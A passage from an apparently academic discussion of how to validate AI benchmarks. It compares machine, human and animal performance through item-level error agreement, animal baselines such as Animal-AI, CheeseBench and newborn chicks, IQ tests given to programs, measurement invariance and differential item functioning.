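| Question | Adults who solved it, out of 5 | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Right | Wrong |
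| 2 | 5 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 4 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | 3 | Right | Right |
| 6 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 7 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | 0 | Wrong | Right |

Both machines score ten points above the average adult. That comparison doesn't show that Machine B fails both questions that every adult solved and answers the one that no adult solved. Its developer should check whether the last five questions were in its training text. If they were, its score may reflect memory. Otherwise, the early questions may depend on something that people perceive easily and this machine doesn't.

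Kang and colleagues use a simple measure of whether a machine and people tend to miss the same questions:

$$\text{disagreement ratio} = \frac{\text{questions on which the machine and most people disagree}}{\text{number expected if the machine's errors were random}}$$

Most of the adults solved questions 1 to 5 and failed the other five. A machine that is right 60% of the time at random would, on average, miss two of the first five and solve three of the others, so it would disagree with the majority on five questions. Dividing a machine's actual number of disagreements by this expected number gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the machine's errors were unrelated to people's. Machine A disagrees with the majority only on question 6, so its ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. Machine B disagrees on every question except the fifth, so its ratio is 9/5, or 1.8.

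In the real data, models that process the image and the question separately made errors that overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the image, though accuracy alone predicted about that much overlap. Models that process the two together made errors more like those of people who had looked for as long as they wanted, and this overlap was greater than their accuracy predicted. Kang and colleagues don't conclude that the models and the people used the same mechanisms, and similar errors could also have other causes, such as a badly worded question.

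Item-level data can also show why people fail. Even under the recommended procedure, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that process image and question together, 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that supplied only 30% of all the questions. The details in these benchmarks' images, which include those in V*, may have been too small for people to see on the screen. A tester who had only average scores would count the models' success on such questions as better understanding. A tester with the item-level results could let people zoom in, then check whether the models' advantage disappears.

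The FrontierMath contest offers a little evidence of this kind. All five questions that o4-mini-medium solved were among the eight that at least one human team solved. If its successes had fallen at random among the 23 questions, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{23}{5}} = \frac{56}{33{,}649} \approx 0.17\%$$

The questions that were hard for people were generally hard for the model too. Faulty questions could produce some of this agreement, because nobody gets credit for a correct solution when the official answer is wrong. But even if eight of the 15 questions that no team solved were faulty, the probability would still be only about 2%. The agreement modestly supports the benchmark, since it suggests that the questions aren't hard only for machines. It doesn't show that the difficulty comes from reasoning, because obscure background knowledge would also make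 a problem hard for both. Statistical tests of whether an item works the same way for people and machines need many more test-takers than this.

The difficulty of the questions also limited what the contest could show about people. The eight teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, all on the same eight questions, so on average more than half the teams solved each of these. Nobody solved the other fifteen, so those questions did not help distinguish stronger teams from weaker ones. A tester could have tried the questions on a few mathematicians beforehand and replaced some with problems of medium difficulty.

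Scores for individual people would allow further checks. A tester could look for convergent evidence by correlating them with the same people's scores on other tests of reasoning, which is impossible with one average. The tester could also test the prediction that experts will outscore undergraduates on advanced questions. The contest couldn't do this well because most teams contained both. Epoch AI would have preferred to have some all-expert teams. Their scores would have given a better estimate of what experts can do, and comparing them with the scores of undergraduate teams would have provided a known-groups test.

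## Testing animals on the same tasks

Even a very good human baseline leaves much of the scale without reference points. In an invented example, two programs score 5 and 12 out of 100 on a navigation test, and almost all adults score above 90. Comparing the programs with adults shows how far both fall short, but not whether the seven points between them matter. If goldfish average 4 on the same test, rats 13 and macaques 40, the seven points look more important, because they cover most of the distance between a goldfish and a rat. Each species' average is an animal baseline, which is the measured performance of a non-human species on the same test or a matched version of it.

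Testing animals can also rule out rival explanations that testing people can't. Adults bring years of schooling and habits from other tests, which don't always help. When people and mice searched mazes for rewards, some people used a trick they already knew, following the walls, and collected rewards more slowly as a result, while the mice didn't. A mouse can't succeed by recalling memorised text, but a language model that takes the same test might, because its training text probably includes many published maze experiments.

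Animals' bodies and habitats also differ from ours, so testing them can reveal that a test rewards a specialised skill. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. It would probably beat most people on a test of remembering where things are, which would be a reason to doubt that the test measures general intelligence.

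Animals can help validate only wordless tasks, in which the subject acts, sees the result and receives a reward. Most tests for current language models, such as FrontierMath, consist of written questions, which animals cannot answer. If a test mixes both kinds of task, good results from animals support only the wordless part.

### Tasks borrowed from animal research

Animal-AI is a virtual world in which programs and people attempt tasks that psychologists first gave to animals. The player steers a small ball-shaped body around a fenced arena. Green and yellow spheres stand for food and add points, while red spheres and red patches of floor end the attempt. The player also loses points over time. One task copies the radial arm maze, in which a rat collects food from the ends of several corridors. Another copies the trap tube, in which pushing from the wrong side knocks the food into a trap.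 The 300 tasks have three variants each and are arranged in ten levels, from fetching visible food to using blocks as tools.

The tasks were secret during a 2019 competition. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, entrants knew only the names and brief descriptions of the ten categories, and their only feedback was a score for each category. This made it hard to tune a program to a particular maze. A program called Trrrrr won, and one called ironbar came second.

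*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compares 30 of the competition's programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The children watched a two-minute video, practised as much as they liked, and had twice as long as the programs for each task. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food and at choosing between foods, but the children did significantly better on the other eight levels. Nobody had previously checked whether the tasks could be solved with a keyboard, and at least six children solved each one.

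The expected group won, unlike in the Λone trial. The differences among the children are less reassuring. A test of reasoning should favour ten-year-olds over six-year-olds, but the main analysis found no significant difference between any two age groups. The groups were small, with seven six-year-olds and ten ten-year-olds. Using the spread of all the children's scores, the standard error of the difference between those two groups is

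$$0.148 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.07$$

A real advantage of 0.1 for the older children would therefore be easy to miss. But the children's patterns of scores were clearly related to how often they played joystick games, so the test partly measures practice with games. Practice probably doesn't explain the children's lead over the programs, because Trrrrr had trained in the arena for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million.

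Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe a newer version of the virtual world, with buttons to press and dispensers that release food. They ran four more agents on all 900 tasks and worked out where each would have finished among the 2019 entries:

| Agent | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its world | 25th |
| A few hand-written rules for approaching food | 27th |
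| Random actions | 60th |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm | 61st |

A program that followed hand-written rules scored just below a modern learning algorithm because it did well at fetching food and on tasks where the lights went out. It had learned nothing, so the total score is a doubtful measure of intelligence, even though the children scored well above the programs.

### Language models on animal tasks

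In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models in Animal-AI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, such as an instruction to turn 45 degrees and go forward. It then received a new picture and wrote another, up to 30 scripts. The models completed some tasks on the first two levels and very few on later levels, and children did better throughout.

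Mecattaf and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the physical common sense that children have, but the models also had much coarser controls than the children. A model that turned 180 degrees received no images during the turn, so it could miss food lying off to one side. Models often lined up almost perfectly with the food and then narrowly missed it. Misunderstood instructions are a less likely cause of the failures, because adding a fully worked example to the prompt made no notable difference overall. The experiment is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

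*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into maps made of text characters. The model can move forward, turn or stay put. It is told to maximise reward but not how, so it has to discover the goal by trial and error. Random actions succeeded 38.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 language models, succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents.

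Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves rather than by testing rodents. The curves record measures such as path length and time spent in a chamber, so he judged what share of trials would have counted as successes after several training sessions. He calls the results order-of-magnitude reference points. Some tasks also changed when they were converted to text. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a pool to find a hidden underwater platform and must remember its location, while the text version prints the platform on the map.

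The scoring rule also favours the models, because each model attempted each task in three views and only its best view counted. The leading models had ten attempts per view. Under this rule, a model with a true success rate of 80% in every view would average about 90%, because the rule keeps the highest of three results that vary by chance. That increase is larger than Claude Opus 4.7's lead over the rodents. Bugaud reports that using only the main view lowers the models' scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%. The best language models may therefore be about level with rodents on simplified versions of these tasks, but the comparison is too rough to show which is ahead.

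### Animals and machines tested directly

A few researchers have tested animals and machines on closely matched tasks. Justin Wood and colleagues work with newborn chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so the researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that chicks learn to recognise an object after seeing only that object from a limited range of views, while machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images.

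The chicks and the machines had received very different experience, so this result alone doesn't show a huge difference in learning ability. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes a fairer comparison. The chicks hatched in darkness and grew up alone in chambers where a single virtual object appeared on the walls. In the tests, the chamber showed that object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar one, and a chick was correct if it spent more time with the object it knew. The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a chick moving around it would see, and trained vision transformers (a common type of image-processing network) on those recordings. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

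Most of the apparent difference in learning between the chicks and the networks therefore came from how people had counted the chicks' experience, as Buckner suspected was the case for human babies. These networks would also have met the standard if learning from one object had been used as a sign of animal-like intelligence.

Showing an animal and a network the same things doesn't give them the same starting point. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports on 16 chicks raised without any solid objects. Even their food was loose grain, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape. Some chicks saw virtual objects that jumped to a new place whenever they were out of sight, yet these chicks still behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are. They probably hatched with that expectation, whereas a network usually starts with random settings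 and has to learn it.

The other direct comparison used mice. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) built a virtual landscape of trees and grass in which the player has five seconds to reach a grey target. A mouse runs on a floating ball in front of three screens, with its head held still, and gets a drop of water if it succeeds. Programs see the same scene as a small grey image. Some trials add fog or other visual disturbances. A program's final score is the average of its mean success rate and its success rate in its worst condition.

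*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program succeeded 96.8% of the time on average and 94.0% in its worst condition. Expert mice routinely exceed 70%, and the organisers had expected them to be hard to beat. According to the competition's website, Mouse vs AI (2025), mice often outperform artificial agents when visibility is poor, and the organisers' own baseline programs often failed in such conditions.

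These figures suggest that the program reaches the target more reliably than the mice do. But the mouse figure is for trained animals that had already reached 70%, so it partly reflects how the researchers chose them. Unlike a program, mice also lose interest once they have had enough water.

The winning network has only two layers for processing images. When Pham and colleagues tried one with 24 layers, it succeeded only 51% of the time in its worst condition. Few people would call the small network more intelligent than a mouse, so the task would make a poor intelligence test. The organisers offered it only as a measure of how well vision works under disturbance, and the mice are a sensible standard for that.

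The table shows which of these studies tested animals:

| Study | Machines | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* | 30 competition programs | 52 children | None |
| Voudouris and colleagues | Learning and rule-based agents | Earlier results from children | None |
| Mecattaf and colleagues | 3 language models | Earlier results from children | None |
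| Bugaud | 13 language models | None | None, only estimates from published studies |
| *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* | Vision transformers | None | Newborn chicks |
| *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* | None | None | 16 newborn chicks |
| Schneider and colleagues | Baseline and competition programs | None | 3 expert mice |

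### A chimpanzee that beat students

An animal that scores higher than people on a test can refute a claim about what the test measures. The best-known case is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee tested in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007). Five numerals appeared briefly at scattered positions on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. As the display time fell from 650 to 210 milliseconds, university students became less accurate, while Ayumu's accuracy stayed about the same.

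If this task measured general intelligence, Ayumu's result would imply that he was more intelligent than the students. Plenty of evidence from outside the test contradicts that, so it is much more reasonable to reject the task as a test of general intelligence. It could still be a good measure of something narrower, such as how much a subject can remember from a glance.

Many people concluded instead that chimpanzees have better memories than people for this kind of material. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that the chimpanzees, unlike the students, had practised the task. They gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. The sample is very small, but it is enough to show that human memory can reach his level with five numerals. Chimpanzees have also reportedly got 80% right with eight numerals at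 210 milliseconds, so the dispute about memory may not be over.

Accounting for practice changes the conclusion about chimpanzees' memory, but it doesn't make the task a valid test of general intelligence. If practised people and a practised chimpanzee get the same score, the test still fails to detect a difference that we have good reason to believe exists.

Testers need a further check before they can call this a memory test. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* found that accuracy fell as the number of numerals rose, even when the numerals stayed visible and there was nothing to remember, so some of the difficulty came from putting them in order. If a chimpanzee gets 80% right with visible numerals and 50% with covered ones, memory accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points of error in the covered version. A tester who ran only that version would attribute all 50 points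 to memory.

### Apes and children

Other animal results undermine the idea that one score can summarise a subject. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. In the physical tasks, subjects had to track a reward hidden under moving cups, pick the larger of two amounts, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution they had just seen, or use a person's pointing or gaze to find a reward.

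| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | About 68% | About 35% |
| Orangutans | About 59% | About 35% |

The overall ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Children and chimpanzees would score equally on a test of only the physical tasks. If social tasks made up half the score, the children would lead by about 20 points. Someone who had tested only machines on the physical tasks could not tell how much the choice of tasks mattered. The anYnt researchers suspected something similar when they attributed Λone's failure partly to its lack of social interaction.

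Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that young children aren't simply better at everything. Another possible explanation is that every tester was human, and following a stranger's gaze may be harder when the stranger belongs to another species. Testing children with a chimpanzee demonstrator would be an interesting way to check this, but it would not be very practical.

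### No agreed ranking of species

The case against using Ayumu's task as an intelligence test relied on a belief that hardly anyone disputes, that adult humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees. Most comparisons between species, such as crows with rats or octopuses with pigeons, have no equally accepted answer. If a test ranks one of these animals higher or lower than expected, the expectation may be wrong.

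The earlier example about Λone shows how much this matters. It gave a 1% chance that people aren't really more intelligent than Q-learning. Now replace that assumption with "rats are more intelligent than pigeons", give it a 40% chance of being false, and keep the other invented figures. The prediction that rats will win then fails with probability

$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.74$$

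If it does fail, the chance that the test doesn't measure intelligence rises from 40% to 0.4/0.74, or 54%, compared with 70% in the original example. The assumption about rats and pigeons is now also 54% likely to be false.

The psychologist Euan Macphail took this doubt much further in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), arguing that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. If goldfish fail a task that monkeys pass, the experimenter has to rule out differences in perception, movement and motivation before concluding that the monkeys are more intelligent. Macphail thought experimenters had not done this convincingly, so he kept "no difference" as the working assumption.

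One weakness of this position is that it is very hard to refute. There is always another kind of food to try or another way of showing the stimuli, so a determined sceptic can explain away any failure. Still, it creates a problem for anyone building a universal test. If the test puts monkeys far above goldfish, most people will count that in its favour, but Macphail would suspect that it measures eyesight or motivation. Experts haven't settled which view of animals is right, so it is unclear whether the result supports the test or counts against it.

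Another objection is that calling one species "more intelligent" than another may not mean much. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a review of 40 years of research. The reviewers argue that comparative psychologists often overvalue abilities that look human, and wrongly assume that cognitive skills cluster in animals as they do in people.

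Evidence on that clustering is mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell (2020) note that researchers have found the familiar positive correlations between tasks in every human test battery. Results from animal batteries are inconsistent, with some signs of a similar structure. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest designing batteries differently to make comparisons between species as informative as possible.

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), a meta-analysis, reports that the usual statistical methods can produce misleading general factors when researchers apply them incorrectly. It found an average correlation of only 0.185 between animals' cognitive abilities. The square of that is about 0.03, so an animal's result on one task accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in its results on another. Among the language models in Zhu's snapshot, the average correlation was 0.79, so the shared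 variation is about 62%.

Unreliable tests may have hidden some of the connection in animals. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 will show up as

$$0.37 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.185$$

Many animal experiments have few trials, so their measurements may be unreliable. But even 0.37 would be a weak basis for summarising an animal with one number.

### Using profiles instead of one ranking

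A tester can avoid much of this trouble by comparing profiles, the patterns of subjects' scores across tasks. For example, a tester can predict that chimpanzees and orangutans will both do worse on social tasks than on physical ones without knowing which species is more intelligent.

A profile of scores across tasks is also harder to explain away than a single score. If the apes in Herrmann's study had been bored or hungry, their scores should have fallen on both the physical and the social tasks. But chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks. A general handicap could produce this pattern only if chimpanzees were better than children at physical tasks and the handicap happened to cancel their advantage. More specific explanations remain possible, such as that the apes responded differently to human testers, and experimenters can test these one at a time.

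CheeseBench shows that an average score can conceal large differences between tasks. Bugaud included a version of Q-learning that also remembers routes to goals it has found. It succeeded on 98% of trials in a chamber with levers and on every trial in the shuttle box, where the subject must move to the other compartment when a signal warns of a penalty, but it scored zero in the mazes. Its average was 31.2%, worse than random actions, so a ranking would suggest that it had learned nothing. Most of the leading language models had nearly the opposite profile, with high averages but only 10% to 40% in the shuttle box.

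The rodents' estimated scores were much more even, between 70% and 90% on all nine tasks. Psychologists developed these tasks for rodents and kept using them because rodents can learn them, so an even profile was likely from the start. The scores are therefore weak evidence that rodents have a more general intelligence than either kind of program. Similarly, the image patches in Firestone's example suited people because researchers had selected them by testing people. A fairer set would include some tasks chosen for birds, primates or machines.

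In the comparison with children, the overall scores of the two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr, differed by less than 0.2%, and both programs did better than about a fifth of the children. Ironbar could use ramps on tasks where Trrrrr failed, while Trrrrr coped with some changes of colour and shape that ironbar could not. Both beat the average child on some tasks in which the lights went out, possibly because programs receive their own speed as numbers while children have to read it off a display. A tester who saw only the totals would call the two programs equally able and would have no reason to check whether the speed display affected the results.

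Comparing animals within a species also avoids ranking species. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, learn the water maze much more slowly than healthy rats. If a virtual maze measures spatial memory, as its builder claims, healthy rats should do better on it than injured ones. This is a known-groups comparison, in which the expected order is well established. The two groups should differ much less on a task that only requires pressing a lever, which checks that the injured rats aren't just ill or unmotivated.

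With forty tasks, a tester has forty chances to find a striking pattern in a profile by luck, so the predictions have to come before the results. Profiles also don't provide the single number that a universal test is meant to produce. To get that number, a builder has to decide how much each task should count, and the animal results help little with this decision because people disagree about which animals should rank highest.

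## Whether the same score means the same thing in a human and a machine

Λone gave a sensible ranking of machines but failed when people took it. IQ tests have the opposite problem, since they predict to some extent how well people will do at school, but a student's short program can get an average score on them.

### A program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012).

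The program answers two main kinds of question. In one, it gets a series of numbers or letters and looks for a standard pattern, such as adding the same amount each time or adding the last two numbers. In the other, it searches a list of 25,143 words for missing letters. If the question is which two letters both complete "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt", it might find "de", which makes "wide" and "dent". It can't handle pictures, directions or odd-one-out questions. On questions that the program couldn't read, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score it would get on average by guessing, such as a quarter of a mark if there were four options. They also retyped most of the questions into a form it could use.

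| Test | Program's IQ score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.3 |

The human average is about 100. These tests came from a popular paperback and various websites, so the scores are weak evidence of how the program would do on an IQ test that a psychologist gives in person.

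The program's highest and lowest scores differ by 53.5 points, more than three and a half standard deviations on the usual IQ scale. A person who scored 112.5 on one test would very rarely score 59 on another. The program did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding, and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language. Its average therefore depends on which tests Sanghi and Dowe chose.

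Sanghi's program could also score slightly better than people on the C-test, a set of letter series that Hernández-Orallo and a colleague built in the 1990s. They measured the difficulty of each series by roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it, and used difficulties from 7 to 14 because easier series looked trivial to them and harder ones were a real struggle. C-test scores correlated strongly with IQ in people, though the trial was fairly amateur. Although the measure of difficulty was mathematically exact, a program that knew a few patterns could solve even some of the most complex series.

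### Detterman's challenge

In February 2011, after IBM's Watson program had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving computers IQ tests instead. He said that he and the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* would help develop new tests that would produce an actual IQ score. Programmers would know in advance what types of test to expect at the easier of two levels, but not at the harder one. Detterman wrote that only a computer that passed the harder level could "be said to be truly intelligent". He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

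Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that Sanghi had already done this eight years earlier. They agreed that IQ tests were a better guide to machine intelligence than chess or *Jeopardy!*, but they expected the challenge to become an arms race. The board could easily find questions that average people pass and Sanghi's program fails. A programmer would then add code for those questions, and the board would have to find new ones. After several rounds, the test would consist of questions chosen because machines at the time couldn't answer them.

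CAPTCHAs are the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In 2012 they were good at telling people from machines, but nobody would have used them to measure intelligence.

The reply is less convincing about Detterman's harder level. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the program passed tests it had not seen before, but its marks came from familiar types of question. A test of new types would have been a much better check, though it would have worked only once, since programmers could prepare for those types afterwards.

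### Why an IQ question predicts anything

Psychologists use short vocabulary tests as evidence of how well children learn in general, because children who learn quickly tend to pick up more words from the same books and conversations. This works only if the children have had similar chances to learn the words. An English vocabulary test would be a very poor way to estimate the intelligence of a child raised in Spanish.

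Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that training breaks this connection in machines. A model's developer determines its vocabulary, so a large vocabulary doesn't show that it learns quickly. Models also get far more practice than people. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by 115 points. A language model trains on more practice questions and old tests than any student could memorise in that time.

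If people who score one standard deviation above average on number series are, on average, half a standard deviation above average at learning a new job, an employer could reasonably use the series as a weak guide to how well an applicant will learn. The same inference fails for Sanghi's program, which is an extreme case. If a programmer adds ten lines of code to handle another type of series, the program's score goes up but nothing else about it improves.

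Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test's g loading, which is its correlation with the general factor in people, doesn't carry over to machines. If it did, a machine that did well on questions with high loadings would show general intelligence. Arithmetic is consistent with this, because its loading is fairly low and simple machines are good at it, but series completion has a very high loading and a small program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, because people do it without thinking, yet machines used to fail at it.

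Roitblat goes further and says that intelligence tests have no validity for machines. This is too strong, because language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate with each other, and a human test might also predict something useful about models, though researchers would have to test models to show this.

### Measurement invariance

A human and a machine can be compared on one scale only under measurement invariance, the condition that subjects of equal ability have the same chance on each question. For questions with right and wrong answers, it requires that

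$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta, \text{human}) = P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta, \text{machine})$$

for every question *i* and every level of ability θ. X is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The machines may still be better or worse than people on average, because the two groups can have different abilities.

A human and a machine take a test with two questions. The first asks for the next number in 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19. The answer is 32, because the gaps are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the next gap is 13. The second says that Joe walks three blocks east, turns right and walks four more, and asks how far he is from his starting point in a straight line. The answer is five blocks. The human gets only the second question right and the machine gets only the first, so they both score 1.

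One careless mistake could explain this. Suppose instead that we test many people and many machines, all of the same ability, and get these rates of success:

| | Number series | Directions | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Machines | 70% | 30% | 1.0 |

The totals are equal, but neither question satisfies measurement invariance, so adding one more question can make either group look more intelligent. If the tester adds another question like the number series, people will average 1.3 and machines 1.7. Adding another directions question instead will reverse those averages.

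The example assumes that the groups have the same ability, which a real tester can't observe. The table could also mean that the machines are more able and the directions question is unfair to them. Two questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A longer test helps if most of its questions work the same way for both groups, because the tester can then use those questions to judge the rest.

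### Checking individual questions

A question that violates measurement invariance shows differential item functioning. As *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains, this means something other than the intended ability is affecting the answers. For example, a mathematics problem with difficult wording can disadvantage students who are good at mathematics but still learning the language.

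Testers usually estimate ability from a subject's score on all the other questions, called the rest score. They can then fit this equation to each question:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R G$$

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, R is the rest score, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a machine. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, p depends only on the rest score. If β₂ is 1.1 and β₃ is zero, a machine has three times the odds of a person with the same rest score, so if the person has a 50% chance of solving a question, the machine has a 75% chance. If β₃ isn't zero, the machine's advantage changes with the rest score and may reverse.

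Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied this method to six chatbots: three older ones (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer versions from the same companies (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). Each chatbot took two tests 20 times. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken.

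The average scores on the chemistry test, calculated here from the published results for each question, were close. Those for individual questions often weren't:

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 16: tracking a solution through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17: conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| 7: matching labels to diagrams of solutions | 97% | 67% |
| 15: gas volumes, with an important hint in the wording | 78% | 37% |
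| All 22 questions | 71% | 76% |

The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions. Two chemistry experts examined flagged questions from the chemistry test and found that the chatbots did well on questions that required strict use of a rule, and avoided some wrong answers that exploit students' common misconceptions. The chatbots did worse with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

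Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of people and rerunning the analysis 50 times for each test. On the entrance exam, the method never flagged a question. On the chemistry test, it flagged three questions fairly often, including one of the original ten. These three were poor at distinguishing strong students from weak ones. A simpler and more popular method produced many more false alarms.

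This check doesn't deal with the biggest weakness of the study, which is that 120 attempts by six chatbots are not 120 independent subjects. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent subjects that would give as much information:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number by each chatbot, and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same chatbot. If ρ is 0.8, the 120 attempts give about as much information as 120/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about seven, independent subjects. The random groups of people contained independent subjects, so they couldn't show how many false alarms come from repeatedly testing the same chatbot. The differences in the table are large enough to be interesting, but they are better evidence about these six chatbots than about chatbots in general.

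The entrance exam is also the closest of these tests to an IQ test. The three newer chatbots formed a separate group on it, scoring well above the older ones. A chatbot success rate near 50% on a question could therefore mean that the newer ones always succeeded and the older ones always failed. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer chatbots' very high scores may partly reflect questions they saw in training. More recent models may well score higher still, but that could also be due to either greater ability or having seen the questions in training.

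A question can work differently in another language even for the same kind of machine. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' answers to questions in English and in translation. On average, 48.3% of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems showed differential item functioning, as did 31.8% of those in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The chance of a correct answer to a flagged question typically shifted by about 38 percentage points. When this many questions are flagged, it is hard to find a reliable set of fair questions to judge the others against.

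People and models also seem to find similar questions difficult. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) estimated the difficulty of college algebra questions from GPT-3.5's answers and from people's, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.87. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.78. Some questions could still be much easier for one group, but these correlations suggest that human algebra tests aren't meaningless for models.

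### Checking the pattern across questions

Factor analysis checks whether a group of questions reflects the same underlying property in both groups. A simple version treats each answer as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where ξ is the property, α is a constant and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading λ shows how strongly the answer depends on the property. If a question has a high loading in people and almost none in machines, it is a reasonable measure of the property in people only. The constants matter too. With equal loadings but different constants, one group would get higher scores than the other at the same level of the property.

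*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and GPT-4 respond to a personality test. One item asks people to rate how well a statement about being inventive describes them, and their ratings should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in the ratings. When GPT-4 was given the test a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6%.

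This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random variation in one model's answers. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, it would give the same answers every time, leaving no variation to analyse. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the test's 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

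There is better evidence against using human personality tests on models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, like a person claiming to be both talkative and quiet. The models' answers could look consistent by the usual measure of reliability even though the expected factors were missing. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behavior.

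Testing many different models would solve the problem with GPT-4's hundred attempts, but researchers have not agreed on which population of machines to sample. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them modified versions of a few originals. If 30 of the 40 models in a sample descended from the same original, the results would mostly show how that family behaves.

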